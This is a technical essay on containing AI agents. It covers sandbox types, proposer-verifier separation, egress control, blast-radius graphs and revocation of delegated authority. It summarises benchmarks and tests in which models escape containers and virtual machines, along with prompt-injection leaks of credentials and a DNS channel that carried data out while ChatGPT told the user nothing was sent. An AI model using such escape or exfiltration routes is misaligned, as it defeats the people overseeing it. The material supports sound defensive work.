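CoSAI's *Who's Minding the Agent?* says that every agent should have its own identity and short-lived credentials for a single task. An intruder on the orchestrator's server would then find only the permissions in use at that moment. CoSAI also requires authority to stay the same or narrow each time one agent delegates to another.

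Somebody has to know in advance what permissions a task will require. That is easy for a refund but much harder for a request such as "find out why sales fell in March", where the agent may have to read some records to find out which ones matter. For such work, an owner can grant broad permission, which brings back much of the risk, or ask the user to approve each extension. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) lists delegated authority among the complex long-term questions that highly autonomous agents raise.

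### Separating the proposer from the verifier

A narrow permission still allows a bad action within its limits, so some designs also require a second component to approve what the orchestrator proposes. Mao and colleagues provide some evidence that this helps. Orchestrators adopted unsafe advice in 34.9% of tasks with an independent check and 63.8% of tasks without one. In many of these runs, the orchestrator decided whether to check, so part of the difference may reflect more careful models or easier tasks. The risk also spread less often when the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action (13.4% of tasks) than when it did so afterwards (56.5%), among tasks where all four sub-agents had answered and contradicting evidence had arrived.

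ElBendary (2026), in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, requires acting and verifying to be kept separate. An actor agent carries out each operation, and a separate verifier checks it against a contract, a precise statement of what must be true before and after the operation. Ordinary code, not a language model, handles structural checks, such as whether data has the right format. Because the orchestrator counts as an actor, ElBendary argues that a compromised one "cannot self-verify its own actions or suppress verification outcomes", and considers three ways it might try.

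It might approve its own action. The separation of roles prevents this, as long as the orchestrator cannot change who holds which role.

A compromised orchestrator might replace the verifier with one that an attacker controls. ElBendary answers that each verifier accepts only a contract with the correct hash, so a false contract would trigger an alarm. But the hash only identifies the contract, so a rogue verifier could load the genuine one and approve everything. ElBendary excludes this case by assuming that any replacement follows the architecture's rules, but an attacker has no reason to build one that does. To prevent this, something outside the orchestrator's control would have to decide which programs may serve as verifiers.

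Finally, the orchestrator might skip verification. ElBendary argues that the missing check leaves a gap in the log, which later checks can detect. This requires a log that no agent, including the orchestrator, can alter. ElBendary acknowledges that the argument fails without this assumption and leaves a formal treatment of such logs to future work.

Even a perfect log would support only part of the claim, because it would reveal the skipped check only after the refund had left the shop's account. Detecting the skipped check also requires a record that the refund happened. CoSAI recommends logs that reveal any alteration, but these would not reveal an entry that nobody wrote. The refund service would have to record each payment itself, so that someone could compare the payments with the verifier's approvals.

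The shop could block refunds that skip the check instead of only detecting them. The verifier would sign its approval of each specific refund, and the refund service would pay only with that signature. VeriWeave's execution zone follows a similar rule. A compromised orchestrator that skipped the verifier would get no refund, whatever happened to the log. For this to work, the orchestrator must not be able to access the verifier's signing key or install software on the verifier or the refund service.

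## What each kind of isolation separates and leaves connected

In the shop, the verifier's signature can be trusted only while the orchestrator cannot reach the verifier's signing key. Protecting the key requires isolation, which means running a component so that it can affect others only through connections the owner has chosen. No form of isolation removes every connection, because a component with no connections cannot return a result.

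### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a service that someone else wrote. Existing protections could stop the service from reading the customer's other data, but it was harder to stop it from passing on the data it needed for the job. Lampson pointed out that such a leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike a badly done job, which produces wrong answers.

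Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- A *storage channel* is a place where the service can write and another program can read, such as a temporary file.
- A *legitimate channel* carries something that the service is supposed to send. The service's owner must receive a copy of the bill, for example, and the service could encode a few bits of the customer's data in the amount.
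- A *covert channel* was never meant to carry information. A service can vary how hard it works the computer, and another program on the same machine can read a message in the changes of speed.

When the shop's code sandbox adds up a customer's receipts, it is in the same position as Lampson's service. Lampson proposed a rule he called *transitivity*, under which any program that a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. A simpler rule would forbid a confined program to call any other program, but Lampson thought this impractical because even ordinary use of files involves the operating system. The shop's package mirror is not confined, so the shop is trusting it not to leak the receipts. According to BTW Media, OpenAI trusted a similar package service, and its models reached the open internet through a flaw in that service.

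Lampson proposed letting the customer determine everything the service puts into legitimate and covert channels. The customer could work out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system could slow the service down or add meaningless disk activity to hide its real behaviour. An option with less overhead is to limit how much information a channel can carry, as safe types do. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing storage and legitimate channels adds little overhead, but closing covert ones seems to slow the system unreasonably.

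Isolation still leaves covert channels open. An operating system keeps recently read files in memory, in the page cache, so a file loads faster if another program has just read it. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (Abudraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that timing these reads can reveal what an isolated neighbour has been doing. The method worked across containers, gVisor and virtual machines whenever they shared cached files. On a test website, the timings distinguished several kinds of user and administrator activity, although the researchers did not attempt a complete attack. Giving each workload its own storage device, or bypassing the cache, weakened or removed the signal.

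### Five kinds of isolation

The host is the computer on which a sandbox runs. Kinds of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host's software the code inside can reach.

| Kind | What stays shared | What breaks it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, plus any files and connections the rules allow | A kernel flaw or a gap in the rules | Some programs fail under the rules |
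| Container | The kernel, often cached files | A kernel flaw or a careless setting | Preparing a set of files for each container |
| User-space kernel | A smaller part of the host's kernel | A flaw in the substitute kernel or in the part still shared | Slower file access, some incompatible software |
| Virtual machine | The software that simulates its devices, part of the host's kernel, any shared folders | A flaw in that software, or a shared folder that is too wide | Starting a second kernel |
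| Separate hardware | Network connections and the services behind them | A flaw or too much authority in a connected service | Another machine, no direct access to local files |

A process sandbox is an ordinary program that the operating system restricts, and it adds the least delay. *Sandlock* (2026), one such design, aims to start in under 10 milliseconds, on the grounds that a container is excessive for a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds.

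A user-space kernel stands between a container and the host's kernel. Programs ask a kernel for files, memory and connections through system calls, and gVisor, Google's user-space kernel, intercepts these calls and handles most of them itself. In the healthcare deployment that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and made reading files 20 to 40% slower. Users would hardly have noticed, since the model took half a second to three seconds to respond. Software that depends on unusual system calls is a bigger problem, and *Sandlock* gives build tools as an example.

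A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't by itself expose the host. A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the simulated devices removed, which leaves less software to attack. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that many sandboxes for coding agents still share the host's kernel, while the main commercial services that host agents' code use microVMs. *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses Amazon's Firecracker, a popular microVM program, because it starts quickly enough for every job to have its own machine.

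An owner who chooses a weaker boundary for speed may gain less than expected. *Readie* (2026) attributes long start-up times to the packages and datasets that a sandbox must load before running a program, and a process sandbox would have to load them too.

The name of the technology is also a poor guide to how well a particular product uses it. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested whether they could reach 14 features used in past attacks on kernels and containers from inside five products with default settings. They could reach five in gVisor, 11 in a product based on ordinary containers, and from 7 to 12 in the three microVM products, so one microVM product exposed more features than the container product did. Exploiting a feature takes much more than reaching it, especially in a microVM, which has its own kernel. The counts indicate how much there is to attack,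 and Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the products by them.

Their findings on updates are more directly useful. The developers of the underlying isolation software usually had a fix ready on the day they announced a flaw. But one product's developers had not adopted a new version for over 470 days, which would leave customers exposed to publicly known flaws.

### How agents get out of containers

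Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, measured how often models can leave a container when told to. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* presents their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, which has 18 tasks. In each task, an agent works in a container inside a virtual machine. The agent shows that it has left the container by returning a secret string hidden on the virtual machine. The virtual machine still keeps the agent from reaching a real system.

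The researchers gave every container a known weakness. Four of these weaknesses are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the container's own settings or software, and six involve the kernel. The agent knows that it should escape but not which weakness to look for.

Each model made five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped about half the time. They did well against careless settings and succeeded in 40% of attempts at medium-difficulty tasks, but never solved the hardest ones. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates that the hardest tasks would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

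These scores were out of date within two months. Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once. It failed 14 times, and each time the sandbox had crashed during its attack. If it made the full 90 attempts, its success rate was about 84%. The larger budget doesn't explain the whole improvement, because three other new models had the same budget and each failed at least 30 times.

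The benchmark shows that a container with a known weakness will not hold a capable model that is trying to leave. It can't show how often an agent would escape from a well-maintained container, because every task has a way out and nobody was watching for an attack. Known weaknesses are easy to overlook. While the researchers were developing the tasks, models found four unintended ways out, two of them through default login credentials on the virtual machine. Specialists building a security test missed those credentials, so the staff of a busy online shop probably could too.

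Marchand and colleagues advise developers to assume by default that an ordinary container is insufficient. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

### Escapes from virtual machines

An ordinary virtual machine may no longer meet that minimum. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test by one of the security company's researchers in the summer of 2026. The researcher told GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of the kind of virtual machine the researcher would normally use as a sandbox, and to read a file on the host.

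In the first round, the agent found a flaw in the host's kernel that had become public a few weeks earlier, but its attempt to use the flaw froze the computer. The researcher installed the available updates, and the agent then escaped through two flaws in a networking library. Fixes for both existed but had not reached the researcher's version of Linux. The researcher then rebuilt the virtual machine's software from the latest source code. The agent worked for about 12 hours and escaped by combining four flaws, three of which were previously unknown.

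The researcher counts three escapes, although the first attempt crashed the host without reading the file. In each round the weakness was in software that connects the virtual machine to its host, such as the networking library, the simulated devices and the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines.

Some conditions favoured the agent. The host ran an older release of Linux with its defences against processor flaws turned off, though the agent could not exploit those flaws reliably and escaped without using them. The agent also ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine from there, so that a crash there would not end the test. When the computer froze, the researcher restarted it. A real intruder would not have this help and might attract attention with the first crash.

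The same agent then attacked Firecracker and crashed the host through kernel flaws already fixed in the latest Linux source, but it did not escape. The researcher calls Firecracker a much harder target and suspects the agent might have escaped with more time.

Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, relayed the results with the verdict "It won't work". That is fair for an off-the-shelf virtual machine and a model with these skills, but it is too broad for all virtual machines, because the agent failed against Firecracker, the one with the fewest shared parts. Still, one failed attack by one model is weak evidence that Firecracker is safe.

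### Why a kernel boundary needs egress control

An agent inside a virtual machine can send its secrets to an outsider without breaking the machine's isolation, because programs normally send data over the network. In July 2026, the software company Red Hat tested this with three copies of the same coding agent. One ran in a microVM. Another ran in an ordinary container with OpenShell, an Nvidia product that limits which files a program can use and sends its network traffic through a checkpoint. The third had both protections.

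The testers attacked each copy in two ways. They tried to send the agent's stored secrets to a server not on the approved list, and they used a real kernel flaw to alter a file in the page cache that other containers also read.

| Protection | Sending secrets out | Altering another container's file |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVM only | Succeeded | Failed |
| OpenShell only | Failed | Succeeded |
| Both | Failed | Failed |

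Red Hat sells the microVM product and chose one attack for each gap, so the table illustrates a difference but doesn't show how often either attack would occur. The testers also ran the command themselves to send the secrets, instead of tricking the model into running it, which was reasonable because they wanted to know what happens after a model has been fooled.

OpenShell's checkpoint ran on the same kernel as the agent, which a diagram of the system might not show. Red Hat warns that an attack on the kernel could alter the checkpoint. Adding the microVM helps protect the host from such an attack, but the checkpoint and the agent still share a kernel inside the microVM.

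Red Hat also says that its microVM keeps the host's page cache away from the agent. The microVM did protect the cached file from changes, but Abudraham and colleagues found in timing tests that microVMs that share folders with the host, as Red Hat's does, can still reveal what their neighbours have read.

### Credentials, network access and stored data

Owners can keep credentials out of the code that benefits from them. The shop does this with its secrets store, and Anthropic does something similar in the cloud version of Cowork. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the tokens for a user's connected services never enter the sandbox, because Anthropic's servers make the calls to those services. The sandbox holds only tokens for the current session, which expire within hours. An intruder in the sandbox therefore cannot steal a lasting credential, but can still request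 calls while the session lasts.

Egress control usually uses a list of approved domain names, as *Tracekit Box* observes. Its strength depends on where the check runs. An intruder who takes full control of the sandbox may be able to turn off a check that runs inside it. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that the security company Armadin took full control of the sandbox and turned off the check in the Windows version of Cowork. Anthropic replied that the attack didn't qualify as a security issue because it requires an attacker who can already run programs on the user's computer. In the cloud version, all traffic passes through a proxy (a program that forwards network requests) outside the sandbox, where code inside the sandbox cannot change its settings.

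Stored data connects one session to the next. If the shop's sandbox kept its files, a program working for one customer could read the previous customer's receipts. This is why Lampson required a confined program to have no memory between calls. Cowork's cloud sandbox follows this rule because Anthropic creates one for each session and destroys it afterwards.

A sandbox restarted from a stored copy is clean only if the copy itself is clean. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* (2026) describes a flaw in which Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac started without checking the contents of its disk image. Someone who could already run programs under the user's account could alter the image and so affect later sessions. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

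If everything is erased, an agent can't continue yesterday's work or remember a user's preferences, so products increasingly keep memories, project files and the state of scheduled tasks. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction that gets into any of these will load again each time the agent starts.

### Anthropic's three designs

According to its May 2026 account of its own products, Anthropic gave each one a different boundary, depending on what the agent needs to reach and what its users can judge.

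The chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The agent has no access to the user's computer, so it can damage little but can also do less. Most of the security work before launch went into protecting Anthropic's own systems and isolating customers from one another.

Claude Code works on the user's computer because programmers need it to. Its process sandbox, which cut approval requests by 84%, lets the agent read files, write only in the project folder, and use the network only with permission. A more privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether the restrictions apply to each command, so a persuasive instruction or a tired user can still cause a command to run unrestricted.

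In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, Claude followed an instruction that an employee had pasted in and sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 tries. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network connections could have prevented the loss, and adds that a human contractor given the same instructions would also have complied. The sandbox, as Anthropic describes it, lets the agent read freely, so preventing the loss would have depended mostly on the limit on network access.

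After the exercise, staff posted the successful prompt in the company's chat system to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read that chat. Staff added a distinctive marker so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

Because Cowork's users may not be able to judge commands, the whole agent originally ran inside a virtual machine, and no process outside could grant exceptions. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the assistant couldn't explain the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the software that runs the model's loop to the host and left only code execution inside. It also moved out the local tool servers, some of which have to work with databases and other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic judges that moving the loop had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still confines the code that Claude writes.

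In its May account, Anthropic said that the virtual machine could access only the folder the user had chosen and one settings folder. But The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* reports that in July, researchers at Accomplish AI found that on Macs, the host's whole file system was available inside the virtual machine, though only to the administrator account. A flaw in the virtual machine's kernel let the agent become administrator. It could then read and change files across the Mac, including stored credentials, without attacking the software that separates the virtual machine from the Mac.

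Accomplish AI estimated that this exposed about 500,000 users. Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix, but the next version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, which in effect moved most users from a virtual machine to separate hardware. A cloud session can reach a user's computer only through the desktop app while it is online, and only in folders the user has connected. But any file the agent opens goes to Anthropic's servers.

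Anthropic concludes that widely used isolation software held up across its products and that the failures were in parts it built itself. The Mac escape fits this conclusion better than it may seem to, because the flaw in the widely used Linux kernel would have gained the agent little if Anthropic had shared only the chosen folder.

### An allowed destination grants every function there

A sandbox can also fail with all its parts intact if a connection the owner approved allows more than the owner intended. This happened when Cowork leaked data to an attacker's Anthropic account, which led Anthropic to describe a list of approved addresses as a "capability grant".

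Stated formally, let A be the set of destinations that a sandbox may contact, and F(d) the set of functions that destination d will perform for it. The owner has then granted

G = ⋃ F(d), for all d in A

or every function that any allowed destination offers. A list of addresses controls only A. In the Cowork case, F(d) included uploading a file to any account whose key the caller held. Anthropic's session-token check left the address on the list and reduced F(d). The proxy that makes this check sits inside the virtual machine because, from Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer's program.

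More detailed rules help only if they check what distinguishes acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. OpenShell can check the type of request and the program making it, as well as the destination. But two uploads to the same service may match in all these respects and differ only in whose account receives them.

F(d) also includes whatever the destination will pass on to others, as Lampson's transitivity rule implies. The shop's sandbox may contact only the package mirror, but if a program asks for a package that the mirror doesn't have, the mirror requests it from the internet by name. Because the program chooses that name, a hostile program could use it to send out information about the customer's receipts without its own internet connection. The shop could close this route by having the mirror supply only packages that staff had already copied, but it would then have to refuse any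 program that needs a new one.

OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections from the environment in which ChatGPT runs code, but programs there could still look up domain names. A lookup sends the name out of the sandbox to a chain of servers to find its numerical address. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how researchers used these lookups to carry out data from a conversation. The replies could carry information back in, and the researchers used them to control the environment from outside.

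In one demonstration, Check Point researchers built a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded test results and described symptoms. ChatGPT told the user it had not sent the data anywhere, but the patient's name and the model's assessment had gone to the researchers' server. ChatGPT normally asks permission before sending data to another company. It did not ask here because the data left through a domain name lookup, which the system did not treat as sending data. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

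In Lampson's terms, a name lookup is more like the bill than like a covert channel, because the system is designed to send it and the confined program chooses some of its content. Lampson's remedy would also apply, since the owner could set in advance which names the sandbox may look up.

### Files that a trusted program runs later

Files are another permitted connection. Claude Code's start-up flaw involved a settings file that an outsider had written in a downloaded project. The program acted on those settings before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a local project with as much suspicion as a request from the internet. An agent can also write such a file itself without leaving its sandbox.

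Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe seven findings of this general type in four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The three work for Pillar Security, a company that sells protection against such attacks. In almost every case the agent wrote something it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran it or relied on it. They sort the causes into four groups:

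- The sandbox allowed everything except a list of forbidden operations, and the list was incomplete.
- A settings file in the project could contain commands, which the user's editor ran outside the sandbox.
- A rule approved a command because its name looked harmless, although some ways of using that command change files.
- A background service with wide powers accepted requests from the agent and did for it what the sandbox had forbidden.

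The last of these is a confused deputy problem, in which the background service plays the same role as Tymshare's compiler. The others mostly arise because programmers have long kept build and test instructions in the same folder as the software, assuming that a person wrote them and a colleague read them.

Cursor's developers fixed the flaws that Cohen and colleagues reported in it, and OpenAI fixed the one in which Codex approved a command by name. Google accepted the two reports about Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity, because an attacker would first have to persuade someone to trust a malicious project. That makes the attack harder, but only modestly so when the targets are programmers who download other people's projects every day. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) records a related flaw in Claude Code, now fixed, in which the program could confuse an ordinary project folder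 with one that holds version-control data, and so run code outside its sandbox.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent which can write the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place". This is too sweeping, since a sandbox still prevents everything that doesn't depend on those inputs. The risk also depends on whether anything outside the sandbox reads the files the agent writes. claude.ai erases its container at the end of a session, so a planted settings file survives only if the user has downloaded a copy.

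When a tool's changes must remain after it finishes, the owner can have them checked before they leave the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* filters an agent's changes file by file before returning them to the host. *Sandlock* can hold back all the changes until the program ends, so that the user can review them and keep or discard them. Cohen and colleagues would also require approval whenever an agent creates or edits a file that can start another program, and would run such programs under the agent's own restrictions where possible. Asking about every changed file would soon bring back the approval fatigue that Claude Code's sandbox was meant to relieve, so the software needs another list, this one of the few files that can start a program. That list will be out of date whenever an editor gains a new feature.

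## How far a compromise can reach and how to stop it

If an intruder gets past one of these boundaries, the harm depends on what else they can reach and how quickly someone stops them. A component's blast radius is everything an intruder who controls it can read, change or stop. An owner can estimate it in advance because it depends on how the components connect, not on how the intruder got in.

### Blast radius as a graph

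To work out a blast radius, draw each component as a point, with an arrow from A to B if whoever controls A can act on B. The blast radius of A is then every component that someone can get to from A by following the arrows:

BR(A) = {B : B ≠ A, and a path of arrows leads from A to B}

*SoK* (2025), a survey of mismatches between agents' trustworthiness and their permissions, reports similar definitions based on the resources a user or program can reach in a permission graph.

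The arrows have to show what an intruder could do with a component as well as what the component normally does. The shop's secrets store doesn't normally act on other components, but an intruder who controlled it would have the credentials for the order database and the refund service, so the store needs an arrow to each.

Following several arrows in a row assumes that an attacker who can act on a component also controls it, which isn't always true. A hijacked orchestrator can send requests to the gateway, but the gateway still enforces the refund limit. The result is therefore an upper bound on how far a compromise can spread, and only if the owner has drawn all the arrows.

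### The shop's code sandbox

Suppose an intruder takes over the shop's code sandbox through a hostile package. The credentials and the package mirror determine how many of the shop's seven other components the intruder can reach.

In a carelessly designed version of the shop, all eight components hold the same credential and accept it from one another. Once the intruder finds it in the sandbox, they can act directly on the other seven.

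In the shop as built, the credentials are separate and the sandbox holds none of them. An intruder in the sandbox can reach only the mirror, which connects only back to the sandbox.

Now suppose the shop's staff save effort by having the orchestrator install its software from the same mirror, and also let the sandbox write to the mirror. The intruder stores a tampered package there and the orchestrator installs it. Arrows lead from the orchestrator to the review reader and the gateway, and from the gateway to the database, the refund service and the secrets store. The intruder can again reach all seven, although no two components share a credential.

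| Version of the shop | Reach from the sandbox | Reach from the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| One shared credential | 7 | 7 |
| Separate credentials | 1 | 7 |
| Separate credentials, but the orchestrator installs from a mirror that the sandbox can write to | 7 | 7 |

A compromised orchestrator can reach every component in all three versions because it directs the others. Separate credentials still help because the gateway's refund limit applies. With the shared credential, the intruder could request any amount from the refund service. So the number of components an intruder can reach is a poor measure of danger by itself.

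The orchestrator's number would fall only if the orchestrator lost some of its functions. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nested limits on an agent's processes, files, network access, request rate and spending. They add that each tighter limit reduces what the agent can do, so the owner has to look for the tightest limits that still allow the task.

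### Likelihood and damage

Blast radius is separate from the chance that a compromise happens and from the damage the intruder does. Someone who can reach seven components may steal from one and leave. Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, combine the three quantities without confusing them. They give each component x a probability of compromise p(x) and each service v a weight w(v) for the harm its loss would cause, then calculate

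expected impact ≤ Σₓ p(x) × (total weight of everything reachable from x, including x)

The result is an upper limit because it counts a service twice if two compromised components lead to it. When the probabilities are small, this makes little difference.

Suppose the shop estimates a 5% chance each year that its sandbox will be compromised. The compromise would cost $2,000 if separate credentials limited it to the sandbox and the mirror, but $200,000 if a shared credential let it reach all eight components. The expected annual loss from the sandbox is therefore $100 with separate credentials and $10,000 with a shared one. Taipale and Lainio conclude that the components most likely to be compromised should control the least. The shop's sandbox is one such component because it runs code that strangers wrote.

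They also tested ways to divide services into domains, each with its own credential issuer. Choosing the domains and credential chains together gave a smaller blast radius than choosing the domains first in 195 of 230 artificial systems. In a replay of recorded traffic, dividing the system reduced expected impact by up to 36% compared with a single domain, but they had to invent the risk figures.

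Taipale and Lainio warn that services in separate domains may accept credentials from one shared issuer, so an intruder who controls the issuer can bypass the boundaries. Their model covers only stolen credentials, not tampered software, so it would miss the path through the shop's mirror. To find such paths, an owner needs to draw every kind of arrow.

### A limit that cannot grow as agents delegate

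An orchestrator can give each agent below it less authority than it has itself. *Bounded Agents* turns this into a theorem about a chain that starts with a user, p₀, and continues through an orchestrator, p₁, to further agents. It defines the maximum blast radius of the i-th member as

BR(pᵢ) = R(pᵢ) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ βmax(pᵢ) − βused(pᵢ)}

R(pᵢ) is the set of resources that the member's permissions cover. The owner scores each resource r from 0 to 1 for the harm its misuse could cause, and this score is blast(r). βmax(pᵢ) is the maximum total score, and βused(pᵢ) is how much of that budget the chain has already used. An agent can reach a resource only if its permissions cover the resource and the resource's score fits within the remaining budget.

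The theorem states that BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁), so no agent in the chain can reach anything that its delegator, the member before it, cannot. The system computes each agent's permissions by removing items from its delegator's, so they cannot include anything new. The agent's ceiling is no higher than its delegator's, and it inherits the amount already used, so its remaining budget is no larger. Any resource that fits into the agent's budget therefore also fits into the delegator's, and the delegator can reach everything the agent can.

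The theorem fails if permissions don't narrow, because an agent with its own standing credential for the order database could reach the database even if the orchestrator could not. Narrowing permissions is not enough if a new agent starts with an unused budget. Suppose the database scores 0.8 and the orchestrator has used 0.3 of a budget of 1.0. Adding the database would bring the orchestrator's total to 1.1, which is over budget, but the new agent's total would be only 0.8.

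The proof fails if the scores differ between agents, such as when the database counts as 0.8 for the orchestrator and 0.2 for the agent below it. If the scores are consistent but arbitrary, the theorem still holds but may be useless. For example, if an owner gave every resource a score of 0, the budget would never exclude anything. The theorem also allows the blast radius to stay the same all the way down the chain.

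Spending limits can also fail when one agent delegates to several others. If an orchestrator with $500 left gives two agents $500 each, neither exceeds the orchestrator's limit, but together they can spend $1,000. Sharma and Shah therefore require that the children's budgets add up to no more than the parent has left, and that the system update the total in one indivisible step. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves a similar theorem and sets the same requirements. It also requires credentials to state the actual limits, because an enforcement point can't check limits that a credential only names. Speed doesn't seem to be an obstacle, since checking each step of a chain took about 0.22 milliseconds in one test the paper cites.

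*Bounded Agents* reports that all 99 test chains, each two to eight steps long, gave the expected result. These tests check that the software follows the rules, not how often real chains satisfy the assumptions. A harder test imitated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, for 609 combinations of AgentDojo tasks and attacks. The limits cut the success rate of attacks that sent data or money out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. Success rates fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that altered records such as calendar entries. In separate tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the limits lowered the completion rate for users' tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve blocked actions, and by 13.9 points otherwise.

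Much of the protection came from rules against combining actions, such as reading confidential files and then sending a message outside the company. These rules have to cover every dangerous combination. On another benchmark, removing one forbidden pair raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. The system also does not keep the history of actions between sessions, so an attacker can read the files in one session and send them in the next.

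### Authority and influence

An agent at the bottom of a chain has little authority, but the agents above it read its answers. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority, which passes down from parent to child, from influence, which passes sideways through whatever data agents read. An agent under someone else's influence can do harm without exceeding its permissions, so limits on delegated authority don't prevent that harm.

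The shop's graph can also show influence, with an arrow from each component to any model that reads its output. These arrows raise the review reader's reach from zero to seven because the orchestrator reads its summaries, even though the review reader has no authority over anything. The sandbox's reach also rises from one to seven, even with separate credentials, because the orchestrator's model reads the results of its programs. The new arrows are less certain than the others because a model may not follow a planted instruction, while a server will accept a valid credential.

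*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) assigns a separate probability to each route a compromise can take. A compromise crosses a technical link, such as a shared credential, with probability q. Along a message link, the compromised agent asks its neighbour to act, and the neighbour agrees with probability p. This neighbour "is not broken; it is persuaded", and acts with its own valid permissions.

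Suppose a compromise crosses each technical link with probability q and each message link with probability p. If each agent has on average c technical links and c′ message links, it passes the compromise to about cq + c′p others. By a standard result for large random networks, a compromise can spread to a sizeable share of the agents only if this number is above 1. For example, if each agent has three technical links with q = 0.2 and five message links with p = 0.12, each type of link contributes 0.6. A compromise that used only one type would die out, but one that used both could keep spreading because the total is 1.2. An owner who measured only the technical links would wrongly conclude that the system was safe. Real platforms are not random networks, and an orchestrator with links to every agent makes spreading easier than this estimate suggests.

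An attacker's influence can also spread between companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a popular tool server that an attacker has taken over. Agents from unrelated organisations call the server and receive the data they expected, with an instruction hidden in it. Some agents include the instruction in summaries for colleagues or partner companies, so it spreads without anyone stealing a credential.

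### Reach grows with time

An intruder needs time to move from one component to the next. A compromise stops spreading once someone has detected it, revoked the access it uses and halted the work already under way. An alert does not stop the spread by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI let a run continue after its monitoring had flagged what the models were doing.

Zhan and colleagues measured how an error spread through a smart-home service. A planning agent gave an assistant a schedule with one corrupted entry, and the assistant used the schedule to answer questions and switch a lamp. When an alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started, the error had typically reached 15 of 81 tasks and caused seven wrong lamp commands. Another 13 wrong commands were still preventable, and the first of those came 7.6 seconds after the alert.

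The researchers then tried blocking the faulty schedule at its source. When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, the block prevented every wrong command, and all 45 answers were correct. When the alert came 15 seconds later, an average of 13 wrong commands went ahead, as many as with no response, and no answers were correct. Cancelling the commands already waiting would hardly have helped. When the late alert came, agents across the service and seven other workflows had issued only one of the 76 preventable actions, and the rest would come from work that had not yet run.

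### Why revoking a credential may not stop the work

Suppose the shop's staff discover that an intruder controls the orchestrator. They cancel its tasks, revoke its credential and shut down its server. A refund the orchestrator requested a minute earlier may still be in the refund service's queue, and the service will pay it because the request was valid when it arrived.

Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* why each of these steps is not enough. Cancellation in the common agent protocols is a request, so the remote service may finish the task anyway. Shutting down a process doesn't stop any jobs it has handed to others. Revoking a credential doesn't affect other credentials created from it or actions that a service has already accepted.

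One proposed solution starts by recording centrally that authority from one source has ended, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service that can cause a real effect then adds a fence, a check just before it acts that refuses anything still relying on the old authority. Finally, the system accounts for every message in transit between services. If any evidence is missing, it reports the result as indeterminate, however long it has waited.

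In a small test, a scheduled action still took effect in both runs that used cancellation alone and in the one run that only ended the authority centrally. The action was blocked in both runs that also used a fence. The test used simulated services, and the method depends on having a complete list of the real services. If a supplier's service offers no way to install a fence or confirm what has finished, the owner cannot prove that the work has stopped.

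Revocation can also go too far. Two teams may share an agent, each with its own right to use it, and if one team's access ends, the other's should continue. *VERA* (2026) removes authority only from agents that depended on the withdrawn permission. If G is the graph of delegations and e is the withdrawn one, the agents that lose authority are

reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

or everything reachable before and not after. In its tests this rule preserved all 320 shared agents that had another valid source of authority, whereas revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation would have cut them off. Zhu and Wang add that a shared agent must explicitly switch to the remaining permission, or it might finish the first team's work under the second team's authority. A valid second permission is also no evidence that the agent hasn't absorbed bad data.

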